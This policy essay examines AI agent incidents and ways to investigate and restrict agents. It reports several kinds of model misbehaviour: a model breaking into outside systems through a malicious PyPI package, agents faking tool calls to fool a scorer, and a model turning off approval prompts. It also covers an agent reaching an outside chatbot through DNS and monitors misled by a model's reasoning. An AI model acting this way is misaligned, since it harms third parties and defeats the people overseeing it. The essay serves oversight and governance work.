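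Terms vary between inquiries, even with the same investigator. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto publication of this METR review but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not an incident inquiry, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

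### What Anthropic learned by investigating itself

When Anthropic assessed the break-ins by its own models, it could rerun the models, examine their internal activity and look through their training without asking anyone for access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

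The model's reasoning text repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic largely accepted the model's explanation and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It withdrew that diagnosis in September after running several experiments.

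In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time during the incident. In another, Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to the upload and reran it from there. When the edits added signs of a real internet, the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time, and abandoned that route only when told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

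A false belief therefore could not fully explain the attack. Anthropic blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. METR could not have run these experiments on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

When a company investigates itself, outsiders cannot tell what it overlooked or chose not to look for. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company discovered them in August while gathering records for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It deserves credit for correcting its diagnosis before any outside inquiry had reported, but the request from outsiders also improved its search.

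Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the training. Its agreement with METR for a separate inquiry allows employees to share confidential information and covers transcripts from outside the incident period. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR had published no findings from the inquiry by early December.

### How an accident board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a legal duty to investigate aviation crashes in the United States, whether or not the company involved agrees. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of that department. The board can inspect wreckage and subpoena records. Airlines, manufacturers and unions contribute technical experts, but the board writes the analysis.

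The board's final report gives a probable cause and does not decide who is liable. Courts cannot admit the report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although victims can use facts the investigators gathered. The board cannot enforce the safety recommendations it publishes, but the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those it receives and give reasons for any it refuses.

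| | METR at OpenAI | Anthropic's assessment | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | OpenAI | Anthropic | The board, under a legal duty |
| Who sets the questions | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | Anthropic | The board |
| How investigators get evidence | By request | From the company's own systems | By inspection and subpoena |
| Who decides what to publish | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Anthropic | The board, within legal limits |
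| Who follows up on repairs | Outside METR's remit | Anthropic | The board tracks replies to its recommendations |

CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, argues that a similar board for AI could find root causes and help developers improve their designs and policymakers write better rules. But the comparison with aviation has limits.

An agent may act differently each time it runs. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. A board that examined only the original run might have praised the model's restraint. The board would need many reruns, and its conclusion would often be a probability rather than a single chain of causes.

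Much of the evidence is also commercially sensitive, but that is a weak reason to withhold it from a board that can limit what it publishes. The NTSB listens to cockpit recordings even though it is not allowed to release the audio. An AI board could likewise read all of an agent's reasoning and publish only the parts that explain the board's findings. It would need strong security because it would hold secrets from several competing developers.

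The hardest difference to handle is that one model runs in thousands of settings. An accounts agent and a hospital agent built on the same model differ much more than two aircraft of the same type. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A fix that works in a short payment task may therefore fail in a long one. A board would have to specify in its recommendation the tools, permissions and task length it had tested.

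Major NTSB investigations often take a year or more, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model involved in an incident. The NTSB issues preliminary reports much sooner, and a similar board for AI would have to rely on such reports more heavily than the NTSB does.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a GovAI policy brief published in September 2026, Zaheed Kara proposes turning that summer's voluntary practices into legal duties. Each of the brief's seven recommendations addresses a gap in current rules, but there is a serious objection to each.

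| Recommendation | Gap | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold | Trivial reports could bury important ones |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Agents can harm outsiders before release | Tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so ordinary results might become reportable |
| Require independent investigation of serious events | EU rules do not require an outside inquiry | Few qualified investigators are independent of developers |
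| Make it easier to trace agents | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it | People can remove identifiers from agents they run themselves |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Evidence can disappear before an inquiry starts | Stored logs threaten privacy and attract thieves |
| Test safe harbours for early, candid reports | Companies fear that admissions will be used against them | Protection could come at victims' expense |
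| Require repair plans, check them and share lessons | EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely | Officials may approve plans they cannot judge, and details may help attackers |

One objection to independent investigation is that many inquiries would require a lot of resources. METR's inquiry into one attack needed three specialists and $400,000 worth of model use, and it still left major questions unanswered. Ten inquiries of that size would use $4 million worth of model access. If a public board accepted that access free from the companies it was investigating, it would have the same conflict of interest as METR. The board could instead pay for access or run open-weight models on its own computers. It could also reserve full inquiries for a few cases a year and let other investigators review the company's work in the remaining cases.

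The case for sharing lessons is stronger. The same outside company built the tests in all four of Anthropic's break-ins. If someone had found the January case promptly and warned other developers, those developers could have checked their network settings before Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Such a warning would not need to reveal how anyone trained a model.

### Which records to keep, and for how long

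The Hugging Face inquiry shows which records an investigator needs, because several were missing or unreliable.

| Record | What it helps establish | Problem in the inquiry | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete transcript, including reasoning | Motive | Resets and early cut-offs removed some activity | Save each step outside the agent's computer |
| Exact time of each action | Sequence and cause | The transcripts had no times for individual actions | Have a separate system record the time |
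| Independent record of commands | Whether the transcript is accurate | At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls | Also log activity on the machine and network |
| Shared files and messages | Coordination | The switch on 6 July erased earlier messages | Copy shared storage before cleaning it |
| Model, scaffolding and settings | Whether the behaviour recurs | Investigators could not run the main model | Keep a sealed copy that investigators can test |

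METR found ways around some of these problems. It estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. When it tested this method on known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The faked tool calls it found were small experiments in which an agent made the transcript show one command or result while the computer had done something else. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but a more developed version of this technique could also mislead an investigator. This is another reason to keep logs out of an agent's reach.

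OpenAI had encrypted the main model and blocked its own researchers from accessing it. Access to a dangerous model should be tightly restricted, but the company could have allowed supervised experiments on an isolated computer. Deleting such a model would make it impossible to learn how it behaves in slightly different circumstances.

How long to keep records depends on how long incidents take to discover. A 90-day limit would have preserved the log of the false police tip, but not the log of the first visa application, which dated from May and was discovered in late September. The EU AI Act will require companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months once those rules take effect. A company that kept logs for exactly six months would have deleted the record of Anthropic's January break-in before August.

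These cases probably understate the need to keep logs for a long time, because a company that has deleted its logs may never discover an old incident. For tests of frontier models, a minimum of one to two years seems reasonable because tests contain little personal information and the developer already controls the records.

Logs from agents in ordinary use contain people's email and purchases, so they need a different balance between keeping evidence and protecting privacy. A provider could keep a basic record of tool calls, times and software versions for a year, and delete message contents and reasoning text much sooner. The basic record of the £840 payment would show which account received the money and which version of the agent sent it, but not why the agent trusted the invoice. Some causes would therefore remain unknown.

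Any sign of an incident should suspend deletion of the related records until investigators have finished and someone has checked the repair. Relying on people to do this in time is risky. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the plane landed safely, but nobody stopped the cockpit voice recorder, which held only two hours of sound and recorded over the event. Congress has since required 25-hour recorders. Software can suspend deletion automatically when a monitor raises an alert or a user complains, provided the company running the agent keeps logs.

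### Checking that a repair works

A developer can test new safeguards against the records of old incidents. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its models' break-ins. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's claims that the internet was simulated misled it. Without the original transcript, Anthropic might have relied on that monitor.

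It is harder to tell whether a newer model is safer. In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Training may have improved them, or they may behave differently when they recognise a test.

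A second investigator can expose doubt about why a model's behavior changed. In October, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the attack that Mythos 5 had attempted during the institute's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models had improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

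The institute's researchers also found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat harmful actions as important evidence even if the model describes its surroundings as simulated. By that standard, a drop from 80% to 30% is progress, but the case should stay open for now.

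## Limits on how agents are deployed

Someone has to decide what the agent may do while investigators are still unsure whether a repair has worked. The options range from a lower payment limit to a ban. A company or a single country can impose any of them on the agents under its authority without waiting for an international agreement. The table lists the options from least to most restrictive.

| Option | Who could impose it | Main weakness | Effect on downloaded models |
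|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions and human approval | User, deployer, builder or bank | People check single actions and miss the pattern | The user can remove limits on the agent, but not the bank's |
| Staged release | Developer, or a regulator that licenses the activity | A small trial says little about an agent with many uses | Only before publication |
| Fast shutdown | Whoever runs the model | Someone has to decide to use it | Only the person running the copy can stop it |
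| Liability and insurance | Legislatures, courts and contracts | Small losses aren't worth a lawsuit | Victims must find the person running the agent |
| Registration of high-impact agents | National or state government | An agent's impact can change in a minute | Honest users only |
| Government access before release | National government | Testers look for rare dangers, not everyday errors | Only before publication |
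| Recall | Provider or national government | People lose useful agents | Copies stay where they are |
| Ban or pause | Legislature, or a company for its own models | Use moves abroad or onto private computers | Very hard to enforce |

### Permissions and approval

An accounts office could let its agent read invoices and prepare payments, but leave a clerk to send the money. One of the seven practices that Shavit and colleagues propose is to limit what an agent can do and require approval for some actions. Users, deployers and builders can already set such limits. These limits work best when software outside the agent enforces them. For example, if the bank refuses any transfer above £500, it will block a larger payment even when a forged invoice has fooled the agent.

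Approval gives weaker protection because people usually see one action at a time. If the clerk has to approve any payment above £500, the agent could settle a forged £2,000 invoice in five instalments of £400 without the clerk ever getting a request. A daily limit on total payments would stop this, but someone has to think of each loophole like this in advance.

An agent can also get around approval with no attacker involved. OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. OpenAI reports that in one case the safeguards missed, the model started a second session of a coding agent with approval prompts switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. The company judged the action low in severity, but a firm that relied on those prompts would have lost their protection without knowing it.

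Software can do some of the checking. OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent to turn on Auto-Review, a tool that assesses risky-looking actions and sends them back to the user, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). People are more likely to read each request if they see fewer of them.

### Staged release and Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), oversight loosens in three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

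The law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Nolla needed an exemption, and Utah could attach conditions to it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants the exemption for 12 months. It covers only the service in Nolla's proposal, and every party must sign any change to that proposal. Paying invoices needs no licence, so a state would have to pass a law before it could put the accounts agent through the same process.

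If a doctor reviews 100 prescriptions and finds no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. After 500 prescriptions without a failure, the bound falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume that the doctor recognises every bad prescription. If the doctor notices only half of them, the bound after 500 is about 1.2%. That rate might be acceptable for a cream whose most likely harm is a rash, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill.

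The weekly sample is instead meant to detect whether the system gets worse, for example after an update. Suppose the doctor checks 50 prescriptions a week. If the failure rate jumped to 5%, the doctor would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first week. If it rose to only 0.5%, the chance would be 22%, and the problem could easily go unnoticed for a month.

Utah had already run a riskier pilot. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and then about 10% at random. Checking each class separately makes sense because an AI that renews blood-pressure tablets reliably may still make mistakes with diabetes drugs. If doctors find no failures in the first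 250 renewals for a class, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.2%.

Introducing the pilot in stages did not settle whether it should go ahead. On 20 April, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged the next day that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter recommending suspension. Less than six months later, the state approved Nolla. A count of clean cases can show how often a system fails, but people still have to agree on who decides what failure rate is acceptable.

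A general agent released to millions of people is much harder to stage this way. At one task a day each, Muse's daily users would get through 500 tasks in about 17 seconds. The tasks would also have little in common. If 500 successes were spread evenly over 50 kinds of task, each kind would have only ten, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above about 26% for that kind.

A provider could expand an agent's permissions in stages, as well as adding users gradually. Agents might only read email in the first month, draft replies in the second, and pay known suppliers in the third, while reviewers checked a random sample of each kind of task. Meta or OpenAI could do this without any new law. The main obstacle is that a competitor could skip the stages and take their customers. Torreggiani and colleagues argue that fear of losing an advantage already pushes companies to adopt AI faster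 than they can control it.

Companies sometimes accept the delay. OpenAI held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But OpenAI sets those standards itself, whereas Nolla needs the state's signature to change its terms.

### Stopping an agent quickly

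On 18 November 2026, OpenAI set out the safeguards it had tightened since the attack on Hugging Face. *Managing frontier AI risk* covers three stages: research, use by staff, and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their containment.

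OpenAI also built a central switch called Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. When monitoring software finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the next time the job asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request that Control Room covers.

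A case from 20 September suggests that the speed of the switch matters less than how long people take to decide whether to use it. An agent in training used a badly configured DNS server, part of the system that translates web names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, more than 250 times as long as 35 seconds.

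One remedy is to stop a flagged job automatically unless someone clears it within a set time. OpenAI adopted such a rule in August, with a 30-minute limit, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It is unclear whether the rule applied to the September job.

Only some of these measures carry over to customers' agents. Cutting off internet access doesn't, because a Dot couldn't buy anything without it. Control Room covers research jobs. OpenAI said in an announcement reported by 凤凰网 that its public services run on a more centralised system with its own means of withdrawing a model and handling emergencies, but the report gives no stopping time for them. Monitoring partly carries over, since OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools but only most uses by customers. After releasing a model, OpenAI relies more on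 the model's training, filters, and investigators who search across accounts for misuse and model misbehaviour.

Stopping a customer's agent can also do damage. If the provider halts an accounts agent after it has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment, the next run may pay the invoice again. A good shutdown would let each agent finish or undo its current step, but this takes longer, and 10,000 agents that each act every five seconds would perform 70,000 more actions in 35 seconds.

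A government could require every company that hosts agents to be able to stop them within a set time and to prove it in regular drills. The main expense would be the monitoring needed to detect when an agent should be stopped. OpenAI put the computing cost of its new monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### Liability and insurance

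A company that has to pay for the losses its agents cause has a reason to prevent them, without anyone writing a detailed rule for each kind of agent. Shavit and colleagues suggest agreeing first on the basic precautions that developers, builders and users should take. After a loss, a court could then ask who had failed to take theirs. If a doctor uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital, more responsibility might fall on the doctor, but if a company sells the same agent directly to patients, more might fall on the company.

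Legislatures can set such rules, and courts can apply older ones. Utah instead used a contract, under which Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Nolla also had to submit those terms to the state before launch. Patients and third parties who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive. A similar clause would help many users of consumer agents, who cannot negotiate the terms they accept.

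Liability works badly for small losses, as the printer is unlikely to hire a lawyer over £840. Insurance could help by paying small claims quickly and charging more to firms that take poor precautions. For example, an insurer might offer a discount to firms whose agents can't pay a new account without approval.

Insurers depend on losses not happening all at once, but many agents run on the same few models. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing £20,000 to an agent's mistake. The insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, or £2 million, so a premium somewhat above £200 per firm would cover them. If one faulty update then causes the same loss at 5,000 firms, the claims come to £100 million, 50 times the expected amount. An insurer could cap its total payout for any one model, but firms would then lack cover when they most needed it.

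### Registering high-impact agents

A register would show an authority where the riskiest agents are. Suppose a national law required deployers to register any agent that can move more than £10,000 a day, change medical records or control heavy machinery. Each entry would name the model, the tools and a person to contact. If the developer found a fault in the model, the authority could warn every registered deployer the same day, including hospitals and firms that had bought their agents from different builders.

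A single country could enforce agent registration through organisations it already regulates. For example, banks could refuse large payments by agents without a registration number. There is little evidence that this would work. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but the database mainly lists products and would not show every office using one.

The hard part of registering high-impact agents is defining them, because a deployer can change an agent's permissions in a minute. If an accounts office raised its agent's daily limit from £500 to £50,000, the agent would go from low-impact to high-impact, and the office might not think to register it. A register would also have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because nobody meant them to access outside systems. It would miss agents used by forgers too, since forgers would not register them.

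### Government access before release

A June 2026 executive order set up a US scheme for examining AI models before release. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. An earlier plan allowed 90 days.

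The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawyers writing on Mondaq also thought that taking part might become almost mandatory, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and invite national-security scrutiny.

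Critics draw opposite conclusions from the scheme's informality. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the scheme rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order created a workable framework and should have made it mandatory. A formal licence would address part of both complaints, because it would have published criteria and a company that failed could appeal. In October the framework was still secret, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner also asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute could lose some of its early access.

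The scheme would reveal little about everyday failures, whatever its legal status. The classified tests measure cyberattack abilities, which an agent doesn't need in order to make a mistake like paying a forged invoice. Thirty days is also too short to rule out rare failures. If a team checked 1,000 ordinary tasks a day for that long and found no failures, it could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 10,000, which would still allow 250 failures a day at Muse's scale.

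Officials could instead require developers to argue that a model is safe, and then examine the argument. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI ultimately wants these to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI. The documents would also cover training, whereas a safety case for agents in use would have to cover tools and permissions that the developer may not know about.

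### Recalling agents

Gary Marcus has called for a recall of open-ended agents with internet access, meaning agents that accept almost any task and can act on outside systems. There is a serious case for a recall, because such agents can be manipulated by hidden instructions, can harm people who never agreed to deal with them, and receive far more kinds of request than anyone can test. A regulator might well order a car off the road if it had a fault that its maker could neither explain nor rule out.

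Hosted agents are technically easy to recall. The 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that a government can take leading models away from their users. It also showed that existing law is poorly suited to recalls, because the directive concerned foreign use of the models, which has little to do with whether an agent works safely. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the episode as further evidence that the United States needs a more stable system of regulation.

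The most obvious objection to Marcus is that a recall would take away something useful. Someone who can't easily use a keyboard may rely on an agent to fill in forms, and a firm may no longer have clerks free to pay its suppliers. A partial recall would be less disruptive. For example, the provider could switch off payments to new accounts but leave the agent able to search and draft.

The category is also hard to define. A coding agent that downloads software packages has internet access, and so does a customer-service agent that looks up parcels. If "open-ended" covered only agents sold as general assistants, builders could avoid the label by selling the same product as a shopping tool that also accepts other requests.

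A recall could reduce oversight. If one in twenty of the 10 million people who set up Muse switched to an agent on their own computers, no provider would be monitoring those half a million agents. Others would use services based abroad. A recall therefore makes most sense for a specific, serious fault, when the agents people could still use are clearly safer than the ones they have to give up.

### Bans and pauses

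The management scholar Tom Davenport would outlaw large swarms, groups of many agents that work together. His proposal is narrower than a ban on all agents, and evidence from 2026 gives it some support. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Vaid found in experiments that cheating can spread from one agent to its neighbours. Testing a single agent does not reveal either problem. A large swarm also needs a lot of computing power, so cloud companies could help a government enforce the ban.

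A ban on swarms would also stop valuable work. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. A law could exempt research, but that exemption might have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were taking part in a research test.

The size limit would also be hard to set. Vaid saw cheating spread in networks of 256 agents and in much smaller teams, so a limit of 1,000 would miss it. A company could also split 1,800 agents into two groups of 900 that read the same file. And if a million customers' agents all read and post on one website, it is unclear whether they form a swarm and who would be breaking the law. It would be more precise to restrict the channels agents can use to exchange messages and the access they share.

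A pause is a temporary ban, and so far companies have imposed pauses only on themselves. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after the agent reached the outside chatbot. It used the time to investigate and add blocks in two independent layers. This is good evidence that a short pause with a specific purpose can lead to a fix.

One company's pause does not bind its competitors. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic had just argued, citing a 186-page risk report, that it did not need to slow down. A national law could impose the same pause on all domestic developers, but not on foreign ones. OpenAI's pause applied to models in development, and customers' agents kept running throughout, so limiting agents already in use would require a different measure.

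### What limits can do about downloaded models

Most of these options assume that a company can change the agent or switch it off. That would not be true if someone released a self-spreading worm that ran on local models, like the one Matias and Zhang cite, which University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026. No provider could halt it, and there would be no customer account to suspend. The model's developer could stop offering the download, but existing copies would still work.

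The Toronto worm was a research demonstration, but freely available tools have already done harm. Torreggiani and colleagues report an October case in which an open-source AI tool for testing security exposed the data of over 65,000 people at financial institutions in South Korea. An open-source tool may call a model that a company hosts, so the case does not prove that a local model could have done the same.

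Limits on an open-weight model work best when imposed before its developer publishes it. Staged release, a safety case and government testing cannot work fully afterwards. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

American law makes even early limits uncertain. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Courts may also treat weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats that question as open and proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. An American licence also would not bind Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer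 of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

Stopping publication would also have drawbacks. An accounts office might run its agent locally because it doesn't want to send customers' bank details to another company, and researchers can inspect a downloaded model in ways they can't inspect a hosted one.

Once a model is public, the most dependable limits are those set by the services that agents use. A bank can hold the first payment to a new account for an hour, whether a person, a hosted agent or a local agent requested it. A software registry can require a human check before releasing a new publisher's package, and a website can limit how many requests it accepts from one visitor. These measures would also slow down honest people, and they would not stop a local agent from deleting its owner's photographs. To recover them, the owner would need a backup that the agent can't reach.
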